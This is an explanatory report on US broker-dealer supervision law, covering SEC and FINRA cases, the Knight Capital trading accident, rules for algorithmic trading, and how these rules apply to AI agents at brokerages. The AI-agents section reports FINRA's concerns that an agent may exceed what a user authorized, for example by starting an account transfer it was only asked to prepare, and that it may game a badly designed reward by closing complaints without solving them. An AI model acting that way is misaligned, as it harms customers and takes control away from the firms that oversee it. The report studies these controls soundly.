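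Kolar urged the SEC to adopt a narrower test, which two commissioners had argued for in a 1991 case, that supervision means control. He said he had no control over Turner because he could not hire, fire, reward or punish him on his own. The SEC rejected both the test and the claim. Kolar took part in disciplinary decisions, his boss gave his views a lot of weight, and sharing control with others does not cancel it. The commissioners also discussed an earlier case about a branch manager's assistant who could only watch and report. They had excused him because his supervision was reasonable given how little power he had, not because he wasn't a supervisor. Limited authority therefore reduces what the SEC expects of a person, but it does not necessarily remove the duty.

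The SEC's test is based on what people actually do, so it can apply more broadly than FINRA's approach to chief compliance officers, which is based on assigned duties. This gives in-house lawyers a bad incentive to protect themselves by staying uninvolved, because a lawyer who gives firm advice about a suspicious broker may count as that broker's supervisor.

In 2009 the SEC's enforcement staff charged Theodore Urban, general counsel of the brokerage Ferris, Baker Watts, with failing to supervise Stephen Glantz, a broker there. An administrative law judge decided that Urban was Glantz's supervisor, because people at the firm generally followed his advice, but found that he had acted reasonably. In 2012 the commissioners split evenly and dismissed the case. Kelley Drye's *Doing the Right Thing Finally Pays Off for General Counsel of Broker-Dealer* points out that the dismissal left the judge's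 ruling, including its broad reading of "supervisor", with no effect. Other lawyers therefore still did not know how much influence would make them supervisors.

A compliance officer can also be liable without being anyone's supervisor. At Penson, the judge found that Delaney had negligently contributed to the firm's violations. When the head of stock loan told him about the difficulties with the delivery rule, Delaney suggested that he write to his congressman. The judge fined him $20,000 for this and other failures to follow up.

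### Two charges that failed

The same judge cleared Yancey, Penson's chief executive. The enforcement staff had charged him with failing to supervise both Delaney and Michael Johnson, the head of stock loan. Between October 2008 and October 2011, Penson broke the delivery rule at least 1,500 times on sales of shares it had lent out. The only measured benefit to the firm was $59,000.

To discipline Yancey for failing to supervise Delaney, the staff had to prove that Delaney had willfully helped Penson break the law. The judge found that Delaney had only been negligent, so the charge failed. The judge added that Yancey's supervision had been reasonable in any case. Yancey met his direct reports regularly, and when he heard about the bad test results, his own staff assured him that the departments were cooperating to fix the problem.

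Because Johnson had knowingly broken the rule, that charge depended on who his supervisor was. Yancey said that in August 2008 he had handed the job to Phil Pendergraft, one of Penson's founders and the head of its parent company. The table of supervisors in Penson's written supervisory procedures still listed Yancey as Johnson's supervisor. The SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Reply to Respondent Yancey's Post-Hearing Brief* argued that this table was the formal designation that industry rules required, so it should bind him. A compliance employee had sent Yancey the table to check more than once, and he had once replied only "Thanks". Other employees had moved from Yancey's list to Pendergraft's in the meantime, but Johnson had not.

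The judge decided that the table was wrong. The employee who maintained it said so in testimony, and several other witnesses named Pendergraft as Johnson's supervisor. Pendergraft denied supervising Johnson on regulatory matters, but the judge found his testimony on this point the least credible in the hearing. A firm's president can delegate supervision to someone with enough knowledge and experience, as long as the president takes reasonable steps to check that the person is doing the job and has no reason to think they aren't. Yancey regularly discussed Johnson with Pendergraft and joined weekly calls with both men, and the judge considered this enough.

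The ruling is consistent with the SEC's practice of looking at what people really did, but it makes naming supervisors in writing less useful. Penson had sent regulators a table that nobody at the firm relied on, and the chief executive had not read it closely enough to notice an error about one of his senior colleagues. The SEC judge considered this regrettable but not a failure to supervise. The staff had the better argument about how a firm should keep its records, even if the judge was right about who supervised Johnson.

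Kevin Upton, chief financial officer of the clearing firm FiCS, won for a different reason. An SEC rule required brokerages to keep a reserve for customers, calculated weekly. Loans backed by customers' securities increased the required reserve. In 58 of 60 weeks in 1988 and 1989, Upton's subordinate replaced these loans with unsecured ones just before the calculation and switched back on the next business day. This reduced the reserve by $20 million on average. FiCS complied with the literal terms of the rule throughout, and several other firms did the same. The SEC censured Upton for not discovering and stopping the practice.

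In *Upton v. SEC* (1996), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the censure. The judges agreed that the SEC could read its rule to forbid the maneuver, but found that Upton had not had fair notice of that reading. The SEC had known about the practice since 1986 but, apart from one settlement with another firm, had done little to tell the industry that it was a violation. The New York Stock Exchange had declined to cite firms because no written interpretation existed, and it did not circulate one until August 1989. Upton had ended the practice that May, immediately after a call from SEC staff. An exchange examiner had informally warned a manager in Upton's department the previous November, but the court did not consider that sufficient.

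*Upton* protects a supervisor when the underlying rule is unclear, but the court did not hold that "reasonable" supervision is too vague a standard to enforce. The case would not have helped Kolar, who knew that selling away was forbidden and objected instead that the supervisor's duty was vague.

### The hindsight objection

One objection to an open standard is that "reasonable" gets defined only after the damage is done. Kolar's case shows how this can happen, because everyone who judged him knew that Czerny's tip was true, while Kolar in August 1992 had only a telephone call from a stranger. Czerny was selling the same notes without his own employer's knowledge, and the leasing company's president later called him a bigger criminal than Turner and himself put together. If Turner had been honest, the interview would have looked like a sensible response to a malicious rumor, and nobody would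 have reviewed it. Published cases include almost no warnings that came to nothing, so they make the warnings that mattered look easier to recognize than they were.

Interviewing the suspect was also a better method than it seems in hindsight. Kolar's boss had seen about six cases of selling away in 37 years, and in most of them the broker confessed when managers confronted him. Even the enforcement staff's expert called it very unusual that Turner did not confess when two managers questioned him.

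In the SEC's first ruling on Kolar, *In the Matter of George J. Kolar* (1999), the administrative law judge warned against using later knowledge of the wrongdoing to judge what was proper at the time. Kolar had to be a reasonable supervisor, not a model one. The staff's expert had listed several further steps that Kolar might have taken, including searching a central registration database and inquiring with the State of Michigan. Under cross-examination, he admitted that some of them would not have helped and said that Kolar needed to take at least one of the others, but not all of them.

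A fair test for hindsight is whether the missing step would have made sense to someone who did not know the outcome. Asking Czerny for the tax form easily passes, because he had said he had it and it was the obvious document to compare with Turner's return. Calling the three customers probably passes too, though Kolar's expert thought it inappropriate to question customers about investments made outside the firm. By this standard, the Salomon executives fell far short.

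But this kind of testing depends on a hearing, and many cases settle. Gutfreund, Strauss and Meriwether settled. The SEC's test for who is a supervisor comes from its report on Feuerstein, who was not charged. The SEC judge in *Kolar* noted that Feuerstein had no plans to return to the industry and so had less reason than most to dispute its wording. The commissioners later adopted the test in contested cases, but its origins give some support to the complaint that the SEC makes up the rules as it goes along.

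The main reply is that any fixed standard would fit most firms badly. Dean Witter had about 400 branches and could afford regional managers, a compliance department and daily reports. A one-person brokerage cannot have an independent supervisor, so FINRA has to write an exception for it. Any fixed number of reviews or inspectors would be trivial for the large firm or impossible for the small one.

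A second weakness of fixed standards is that a firm can meet them without preventing the harm they are meant to prevent. If the law had required only that Dean Witter review the mail, send out statements and collect its questionnaires, Kolar would have had a good defense while Turner's customers went on losing money. FiCS followed a precise rule, doing its calculation every week exactly as written, but moved its loans around the deadline.

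The open standard is therefore worth keeping, but regulators can do more to explain in advance what it requires. FINRA does this when it publishes required procedures and guidance on sampling. The SEC did it badly before *Upton*, when it watched a common practice for about three years without telling most firms its view. The court required only that the SEC tell the industry about a change in what it enforces before punishing a supervisor for not knowing about it.

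## How was the duty extended to trading algorithms?

The manager of Dean Witter's Hayward branch could check 50 to 70 order tickets a day because people wrote the orders. A trading algorithm is a program that generates orders and sends them to the market without anyone approving each one, and by 2010 such programs could send more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that introduced its main rule on the subject, describes a hypothetical program that malfunctions and keeps sending orders averaging 300 shares at $20 a share. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million, which a branch manager checking 70 tickets a day would need almost seven years to review.

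Reviewing orders afterwards can reveal manipulation and other patterns, but it comes too late to prevent this kind of loss. Much of the supervision has to happen while the firm builds and tests the program, or through automatic limits that block a bad order before it reaches an exchange. FINRA's general supervision rule, Rule 3110, already applied to algorithmic trading. Between 2010 and 2016, the SEC and FINRA added more specific rules and guidance on automatic limits, how firms build and test their algorithms, and who needs a license to build them.

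### Limits that block an order

A hedge fund that is not a member of an exchange can trade there by using a broker-dealer's identification code. In 2010 some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange, bypassing the broker's systems, with no checks. People in the industry called this "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them. The SEC understood that some brokers relied on customers' assurances that the customers had their own controls.

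The SEC ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, which firms had to follow from July 2011. *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011) requires a broker-dealer with access to an exchange to have controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they seem to duplicate other orders. Other controls cover legal compliance, for example by blocking orders in securities that a customer is not allowed to trade. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

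These checks have to be automatic for almost all modern trading. Under the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker on an exchange floor can check an order by hand if it arrives by telephone, is written on a paper ticket and trades manually. If any electronic system is involved in carrying out the trade, the firm needs automated checks.

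The firm must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can use software from an exchange or from a vendor independent of the customer, but it can't rely only on the provider's assurance that the software works. Only the firm may adjust the limits, and it must be able to do so in real time. As a narrow exception, the firm can assign some of the legal-compliance checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and knows the end customer better. The firm is still responsible for the system as a whole.

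The SEC did not say what the limits should be. Its staff wrote that setting a dollar amount requires "reasonable business judgment", and that a firm should be prepared to show why it chose the amount and how it meaningfully limits the firm's exposure. The rule still depends on what is reasonable, even though it looks mechanical. Unlike the branch managers in the earlier cases, the firm has to make and document this judgment in advance.

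At least once a year, the firm must review whether the controls are effective. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This certification is more demanding than the certification of processes under FINRA's Rule 3130.

The SEC (2025) estimates that the Market Access Rule applies to about 500 broker-dealers and takes each of them 160 hours a year. In June 2026 the agency proposed repealing several central rules on how stock markets handle orders, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) lists the Market Access Rule only among the provisions that need conforming amendments.

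### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalized under the Market Access Rule. The broker-dealer accounted for roughly ten percent of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's automated router, SMARS, split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, included a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg would still work properly if activated.

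The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for retail orders on August 1, 2012. Knight's new code for the program reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete the Power Peg code so that the flag would switch on only the new function. It began installing the new code in stages on July 27, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

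At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's internal systems began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technology staff tried to find the problem while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made things worse because orders reaching those servers then activated Power Peg there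 too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stock it did not own. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over ten percent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

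Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $12 million, according to the SEC (2013), and agreed to have an independent consultant review its controls and its software development. The SEC identified a separate breach of the Market Access Rule for each of the main failures:

| What went wrong at Knight | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| SMARS had no check comparing the orders leaving it with those that had entered it | Controls that reject erroneous and duplicate orders |
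| The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders | Automatic rejection of orders that would exceed a capital limit for the whole firm |
| No second person checked the installation, nobody retested the old code, and staff had no guidance on disconnecting a faulty system | A system of controls and procedures reasonably designed to manage the risks of market access |
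| The written description of Knight's controls left out important trading desks and systems | An adequate written description, kept with the firm's records |
| Reviews mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned | Regular review of whether the controls were effective overall |
| The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply | Certification that the controls and procedures did comply |

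The last breach was a drafting mistake that did not contribute to the accident, and the SEC accepted that the chief executive believed the controls complied. The SEC treated the wording as important anyway, because a firm can have a process for checking its controls and still have bad controls.

The missing capital limit was a more serious failure. Knight had people overseeing its trading in real time, and senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing when the market opened. But their monitoring tool only displayed trades that had already happened. It sent no alerts, did not show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop an order. Staff could not tell where the trades were coming from or shut them off quickly enough.

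Knight had also received a warning the previous October. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders to the market.

### A violation without a wrongdoer

The SEC did not need to prove fraud or any intent to break the law. It found that Knight had violated the rule "willfully", but in this context that means only that a person knows what they are doing, even if they don't know it is illegal. The agency dated the violation from July 2011 at the latest, over a year before the August 1 accident, so Knight would have been breaking the rule even if the accident had not happened.

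The SEC also did not charge Knight with failure to supervise. That charge requires a violation by another person, and it is hard to see who that would have been. The technician who missed a server had made an ordinary mistake, and the program that sent the orders was not a person. The Market Access Rule avoids this difficulty by requiring the firm to maintain its own controls, much as Rule 3110 does. This is probably the most useful legal feature for anyone thinking about AI agents, because a regulator can enforce such a rule without deciding whether software can commit a violation.

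Some of the SEC's criticism relies on hindsight. The 97 emails look like an obvious warning only in retrospect, because they were automatic messages that nobody was expected to read, at a firm with a great many systems. Knight's failure to retest old code in 2005 came five years before the rule existed. The criticism that no second person checked the installation is fairer, because a check would have taken little effort and other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code. The criticism about the capital limit is the fairest, because the rule expressly required firms to block orders over such a limit, and Knight's reviewers had over a year to notice that Knight was not doing so.

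The $12 million penalty was less than three percent of what Knight lost on the trades. Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident, but it failed to do so. Fear of a large loss does not help much if nobody at the firm realizes the loss is possible. A required review could reveal the risk, but only if the reviewers look for missing controls, and Knight's reviewers mostly listed the controls it had.

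### Supervising the way an algorithm is built

Knight's accident began with how the firm stored, changed and installed its code, and the Market Access Rule contains almost nothing specific about those activities. FINRA gave more detailed advice in *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (March 2015), which suggests practices in five areas. FINRA's staff drew most of them from problems they had found in examinations and investigations.

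In the first area, risk assessment and response, FINRA suggests that firms review their trading activity as a whole and consider setting up a committee that includes people from outside the trading business, such as support and control staff. Such a committee at Knight might have asked whether the problem with the test data could occur elsewhere. FINRA adds that the committee can't replace registered supervisors, presumably because it's easy to lose track of who is responsible when a committee is in charge.

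FINRA wants supervision to start during software development, well before an algorithm trades. A firm should track new code and material changes, review test results, and require approvals suited to the size of the change. It should be able to disable an algorithm in very few steps. Where feasible, it should start a new strategy at a small scale and expand only as results come in. FINRA also recommends a short, plain description of what each algorithm is supposed to do, so that compliance staff and regulators can understand its purpose without reading the code.

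Testing and validation should be independent of the people who wrote the code. Significant tests should run in an environment separate from live trading and, as far as practicable, cover fast or adverse markets. The firm should keep a record of the tests, their results, and how it fixed any significant defects.

Supervision continues once a trading system is live. FINRA's suggestions for this stage include alerts and reconciliation, the comparison of two sets of records that should agree. At Knight, one part of the order system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but SMARS never received this information. An automatic comparison of the two could have caught the problem within seconds. Firms should also limit the number of messages an algorithm can send and restrict traders' ability to override the controls.

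In the fifth area, compliance, one suggestion is to monitor how algorithms interact. If a trading desk runs one algorithm that is buying a stock and another that is selling it, the two may trade with each other and make the stock look more active than it is, even though each looks normal on its own. A separate FINRA rule requires firms to have procedures to prevent a pattern of such self-trades when the orders come from a single algorithm or desk, or from related ones. FINRA generally regards trades between unrelated algorithms as genuine. Firms therefore have to know which of their algorithms are related, which they cannot learn by reviewing each one separately.

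None of these practices is mandatory, but firms must have appropriate procedures for reviewing and testing their algorithms. FINRA says that following the whole list would not necessarily satisfy a firm's obligations, though it accepts that a reasonable program will not foresee every failure. Much like the supervisors of salespeople, firms have good advice but no assurance that following it will be enough. The list is also based on past failures, so it may not prevent new kinds. The SEC had criticized Knight for a similar weakness, because the firm responded too narrowly to its earlier accident.

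### Licensing the builder

A person who trades shares for a brokerage has to pass an exam and register with FINRA. By 2015, programmers, often unlicensed, were writing software that did the same job. FINRA was concerned that some of them did not know the trading rules and that their algorithms broke those rules as a result, for example by failing to mark short sales correctly. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-06* (2015) proposed requiring the people mainly responsible for such software to register too.

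The SEC (2016) approved the rule in April 2016. It applies to people at a brokerage who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and to those who supervise or direct this work day to day. They must register as Securities Traders, which means passing the same exam as human traders and meeting the same continuing education requirements. The firm must also assign each of them to a registered principal.

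If a head trader decides what an algorithm should do and a lead developer runs the team that builds it, both have to register, but a junior programmer who writes code to the lead developer's instructions does not. A modification is generally "significant" if it affects the strategy's logic. Replacing a strategy's benchmark index would usually count, but switching data vendors usually would not. The definition of an algorithmic trading strategy excludes programs that only suggest trades and simple routers that pass on whole orders. SMARS would presumably have been covered, because it split orders.

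FINRA wants at least one identifiable person to understand both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the product complies with the law. The program never holds a license. If it breaks the rules, FINRA can question that person and, if necessary, discipline them along with the firm.

Registration works less well when a firm buys its software. If a brokerage hires an outside company to build a custom algorithm, the person at the brokerage who directs the work must register. If it buys a finished product and doesn't significantly modify it, the builder may be outside FINRA's jurisdiction. In either case, the firm is responsible for what the algorithm does, and whoever monitors its performance must register.

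It is not clear how much harm the registration rule prevents. FINRA said that better education could have prevented some of the problems it had seen, but it did not estimate how many. The exam covers securities regulation, so the rule would probably have done little for Knight, where the immediate problem was an incomplete installation. The technician might not have needed to register anyway. The rule's stronger justification is that it makes a firm decide who is responsible for an algorithm before the algorithm starts trading.

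### Unauthorized changes at Two Sigma

A firm also has to control what its developers do after an algorithm is running. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers, which use computer models to choose investments for their clients. Because the firms are investment advisers, the case fell under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 rather than the Market Access Rule and FINRA's rules for broker-dealers.

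Employees at Two Sigma had recognized weaknesses in some of its models by March 2019, but Two Sigma did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. The SEC found that Two Sigma had failed to adopt adequate written procedures and to supervise the employee. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties and had already repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts.

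The SEC could use the Advisers Act's own failure-to-supervise provision against Two Sigma because a person had tampered with the models. If an internal fault in the models had produced the same bad investments, the agency would have had to rely on the other charge, about procedures. Two Sigma had a much weaker excuse than Knight, because people at Two Sigma knew about the weaknesses for more than four years, while Knight's reviewers had not thought about a malfunction in SMARS.

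### From trading algorithms to AI agents

Some of this applies to AI agents unchanged. SEC staff interpret the Market Access Rule to cover all orders, whether a trader enters them or a computer generates them. If a brokerage lets an AI agent send orders to an exchange, those orders must pass the same automatic checks as any others, and the checks don't depend on understanding why the agent placed them.

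Organizations in other industries could set similar limits on any action they can count. A deployer could cap how much money an agent can pay out in a day, how many files it can delete, or how many people it can email, and keep those caps where the agent can't change them. Knight's experience suggests that the caps should stop the agent automatically, and that staff should know in advance when to disconnect it. Starting small, testing independently and naming a responsible person also make sense for agents.

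But trading algorithms are unusually easy to limit. An order contains a security, a price and a quantity, and the firm can check it at the connection it must pass through to reach an exchange. An AI agent may be able to send emails, browse websites, run code and update records, so the deployer would need checks in several places. Numerical limits would also miss many of its harmful actions. For example, a message that misleads a customer about a fee can be the same length as an honest one and go to the same address, and a limit on the number of messages wouldn't block it.

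The algorithms also had narrow tasks, so a firm could define a correct result exactly. The child orders that SMARS completed should never have added up to more shares than the parent order, and a simple program could have checked this for every order. No similar arithmetic check exists for an agent that handles customer complaints. A tester can try it on a thousand sample complaints, but someone has to judge each answer, and the next real complaint may be unlike any of the samples.

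The third difference is that people could read the algorithm's code. Investigators could trace Knight's accident to a counter the firm had moved in 2005 and a server it had missed in 2012. An AI agent's behavior depends largely on a trained model with billions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote by hand. Reading them does not reveal what the agent will do the way reading a program can. FINRA's short description of an algorithm's intended function would still be useful for an agent, but nobody could check it against the code in the same way.

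This last difference is easy to overstate. Knight could have read its own code at any time in the seven years after it moved the counter, but it didn't. When its staff looked for the fault during the accident, they misunderstood it and removed the wrong code. That morning, Knight needed a limit that would stop the orders and someone with permission to disconnect the router. A deployer can have both without being able to read the model.

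The licensing rule is harder to apply to AI agents. Most deployers use a model that another company built, much like a brokerage that buys a finished algorithm, and the people who understand the model best work for the developer. A deployer can still change an agent substantially by rewriting its instructions in plain English. Under FINRA's test, that would often be a significant modification because it changes the logic the agent follows, but the person making it might be an office manager who has never thought of this as developing software.

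## How do the rules apply to AI agents inside brokerages?

FINRA has no separate rulebook for AI agents. A brokerage that uses them must follow the same rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping that cover the rest of its business. Most of what FINRA has published about agents consists of suggestions, and as of December 2026 it is still drafting guidance on AI tools. It has also proposed ending the general requirement that a registered principal approve retail communications before use.

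### FINRA's statements on agents

In its 2024 Regulatory Notice 24-09, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. According to InvestmentNews' *Follow the rules, ask questions when using gen AI, Finra tells firms*, FINRA stressed that they apply whether a firm builds or buys its AI tools.

FINRA went into more detail in *GenAI*, a section of its annual oversight report released in December 2025. This was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a client update from the law firm Debevoise. It still appears to be the latest edition.

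FINRA is concerned that agents may act without human review or approval, and may go beyond what the user authorized or intended. For example, if a broker asks an agent to collect the paperwork for an account transfer, the agent might also start the transfer. When an agent takes many steps, it can be hard to tell afterwards why it acted as it did. A badly designed reward (the score developers use to train a model) could also lead to decisions that hurt investors. An agent trained to close complaints quickly might close them without solving the customers' problems. FINRA adds that agents may misuse sensitive data, and that general-purpose agents may lack knowledge of the securities business.

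FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require human oversight, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, it suggests testing for privacy, reliability and accuracy, keeping logs of prompts and outputs, and recording which version of a model the firm used and when. Without the version record, a firm may be unable to reproduce a problem if the vendor has updated the model by the time a customer complains.

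FINRA has also described what firms are doing with agents. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, reports that firms were moving from discussing agents to early practical use. He lists six types that the industry was beginning to explore:

- conversational agents, which answer questions and carry out tasks across several systems
- software development agents, which write, test and debug code
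- fraud detection agents
- surveillance agents, which look for market manipulation, insider trading and money laundering
- process automation agents, which run business workflows
- trade execution agents, which develop trading strategies and place orders

Different types of agent need quite different supervision. The Market Access Rule's automatic checks cover a trade execution agent's orders but not what a conversational agent tells a customer. A surveillance agent does part of a supervisor's job, so if it works badly, the firm may fail to notice misconduct by its staff. Ruppert names no firms and does not say who is responsible for their agents, but he warns that agents may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision assumes.

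### Which statements bind firms

| Statement | What it means for a firm using AI agents | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 3110 | The firm needs a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business | Yes |
| Rule 2210 | Communications must be fair and balanced, and a registered principal must approve most retail communications before use | Yes |
| Market Access Rule | Orders must pass automatic checks before reaching an exchange | Yes |
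| Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) | Existing rules apply to AI | It restates binding rules but adds none |
| Oversight report (December 2025) | Firms may wish to consider controls suited to each agent | No |
| Post on agents (January 2026) | FINRA shares what it has observed at firms | No |
| Regulatory Notice 26-14 (July 2026) | Firms would decide by risk which retail communications need approval before use | Not yet, because it is a proposal |

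FINRA's oversight report uses phrases like "may wish to consider", and Ruppert's post includes a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

In practice, firms can't treat the suggestions as optional. Rule 3110 requires a reasonable system, and an examiner deciding what was reasonable may well ask why a firm ignored a risk that FINRA had described in print. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the report as a sign that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adjusted quality-control testing. *FINRA's GenAI Playbook*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, says FINRA expects firms' governance to keep pace with their use of AI. Both readings are sensible as advice, but they treat steps that the report says firms "may" take as nearly mandatory.

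The SEC is taking a similar approach. Its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, announced in October (SEC, 2026), contain no new rules. *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026) reports that examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI is consistent with their existing legal, compliance and supervisory duties. In a 2026 survey of investment advisers, which the SEC regulates under a separate statute, about 72 percent said they had increased their compliance testing around AI.

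FINRA's rules don't require a person at a brokerage to review everything the firm creates with AI. A firm can review much of its correspondence by sampling, whether a person or software writes it. Some advice is stricter than the rules. Randall quotes Leila Shaver, founder of My RIA Lawyer, as saying that the SEC wants a human to review anything a firm creates with AI.

According to Risk Management Magazine's *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (2026), regulators are applying their existing rules to AI and enforcing them. However, FINRA and the SEC do not seem to have publicly disciplined a brokerage yet over its supervision of an AI agent. The Two Sigma case concerned an employee who tampered with investment models, and other cases involve ordinary software.

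FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* is a useful warning for firms that want AI to do their monitoring. It describes a firm that had turned off its surveillance for prearranged trading, even though other broker-dealers had asked about more than 40 of its customers. After the firm turned it on, the system produced over 10,000 alerts that nobody reviewed. At times the firm relied on a single employee to review surveillance alerts, and when it added staff, it gave them no written training or guidance. An AI agent could have worked through those alerts in a day, but the firm would then have needed someone to check which alerts the agent dismissed and why.

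### The proposal to drop universal pre-use approval

Rule 2210 sorts written communications by audience. A communication to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a retail communication, one to 25 or fewer is correspondence, and one only to institutional investors is an institutional communication. Firms have some freedom in how they review correspondence and institutional communications. A registered principal must approve each retail communication before use, with exceptions such as posts in an interactive online forum and communications that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services.

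These distinctions are hard to apply to AI agents. Suppose an agent sends customers a message promoting a bond fund. If it reaches 20 retail customers in a month, the message is correspondence. If the agent sends it to six more that month, it becomes a retail communication, which a registered principal should have approved before the first customer received it. Whether approval is required also depends on whether the text promotes or recommends anything, which may not be determined until the agent writes it.

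In Regulatory Notice 26-14, published on July 9, 2026, FINRA (2026) acknowledged these difficulties and said that the potential speed and volume of AI output make them worse. Firms and others had also told FINRA that mandatory approval by a registered principal fits poorly with using AI to review communications. AI was only part of the reason for the proposal, since FINRA also wants to stop distinguishing between "static" and "interactive" social media posts because most posts now have features of both.

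Under the proposal, each firm would write procedures that determine which categories of retail communications need a registered principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to be reasonably designed to ensure that communications meet FINRA's content standards. If a firm let some retail communications go out without prior review, it would have to train its people in the procedures, document the training, and use surveillance and follow-up to make sure they complied. It would also have to keep evidence that it carried out the procedures and give that evidence to FINRA on request. These requirements resemble the two parts of the statutory defense.

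A firm would weigh at least eight factors:

- how complex the product or service is, and how well the firm or its associated person knows it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including anyone paid to help or endorse it
- whether it makes a recommendation or promotes a product or service of the firm
- whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party
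- whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or individual
- whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
- the medium and method of distribution
- any history of problems with the firm's or its people's communications about particular products, services or methods

A short educational post about saving for retirement would probably score low on most of these. A paid influencer's video comparing the past returns of a complicated product would score high, and a careful firm would still have a registered principal approve it.

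The factor about the preparer's qualifications is hard to apply when the preparer is software. FINRA says a firm may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool. This is reasonable, but those people may never see the communication itself, so their experience is weaker evidence of its quality than a human author's would be.

The standards for communications would stay the same. Communications must be fair and balanced and must not mislead, and the firm is fully responsible for them whether a person or an AI tool wrote them. A firm could still approve every retail communication in advance if it found this cheaper or more suitable.

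### What might customers lose?

FINRA concedes that the change may reduce oversight of some communications, but it doesn't expect "any material loss of investor protections". FINRA's own figures help assess that expectation, though they don't separate AI-generated communications from others.

From 2023 through 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use and found 10 percent of them noncompliant. Staff also reviewed 4,501 that firms had filed before first use and found 24 percent noncompliant. New firms caused most of the difference, filing 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant communications in this smaller group.

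Rule 2210 generally requires a registered principal to approve a retail communication before the firm files it. So about 17,000 of the communications filed after use broke the standards even though a registered principal should already have approved most of them. Pre-use approval clearly misses many violations. But the figures don't show how many bad communications it stopped, or how many more of them people would write if they knew that nobody would check first. The 10 percent figure also may not be typical, because firms have to file only certain kinds of communications.

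FINRA's review is too slow to replace approval inside the firm. A firm generally has ten business days after first use to file the communications that FINRA requires, and in 2025 the staff took another 15 business days on average to review them. A misleading claim could circulate for about five weeks before FINRA objected, and an AI agent can repeat it to many customers in that time. A firm that stops approving its agent's messages in advance needs its own check that works within hours or days.

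### Responses to the proposal

Several commenters to FINRA support dropping universal approval but want more detail about what would replace it. *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* supports the effort to modernize the rule. ICFDT, which issues credentials in derivatives trading, also supports the change and comments only on the factor about preparers' qualifications. It discloses that it would benefit if FINRA gave weight to credentials.

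Gupta (2026), a data scientist who works on financial models, offers the most ambitious alternative. *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210* argues that firms should supervise the model instead of the message. Reviewing a single message is a reasonable control when a person wrote it, but Gupta calls it "theater" when the message is one of ten thousand that a model drafted. Gupta wants firms to borrow from model risk management, which banks use for models with serious financial consequences. Before deployment, a firm would test its AI system for failures that Rule 2210 is meant to prevent, such as prohibited claims, misleading performance figures and missing risk disclosures. It would then monitor live output for the same failures and send high-risk communications to a person. People independent of the business using the system would assess it and document its weaknesses.

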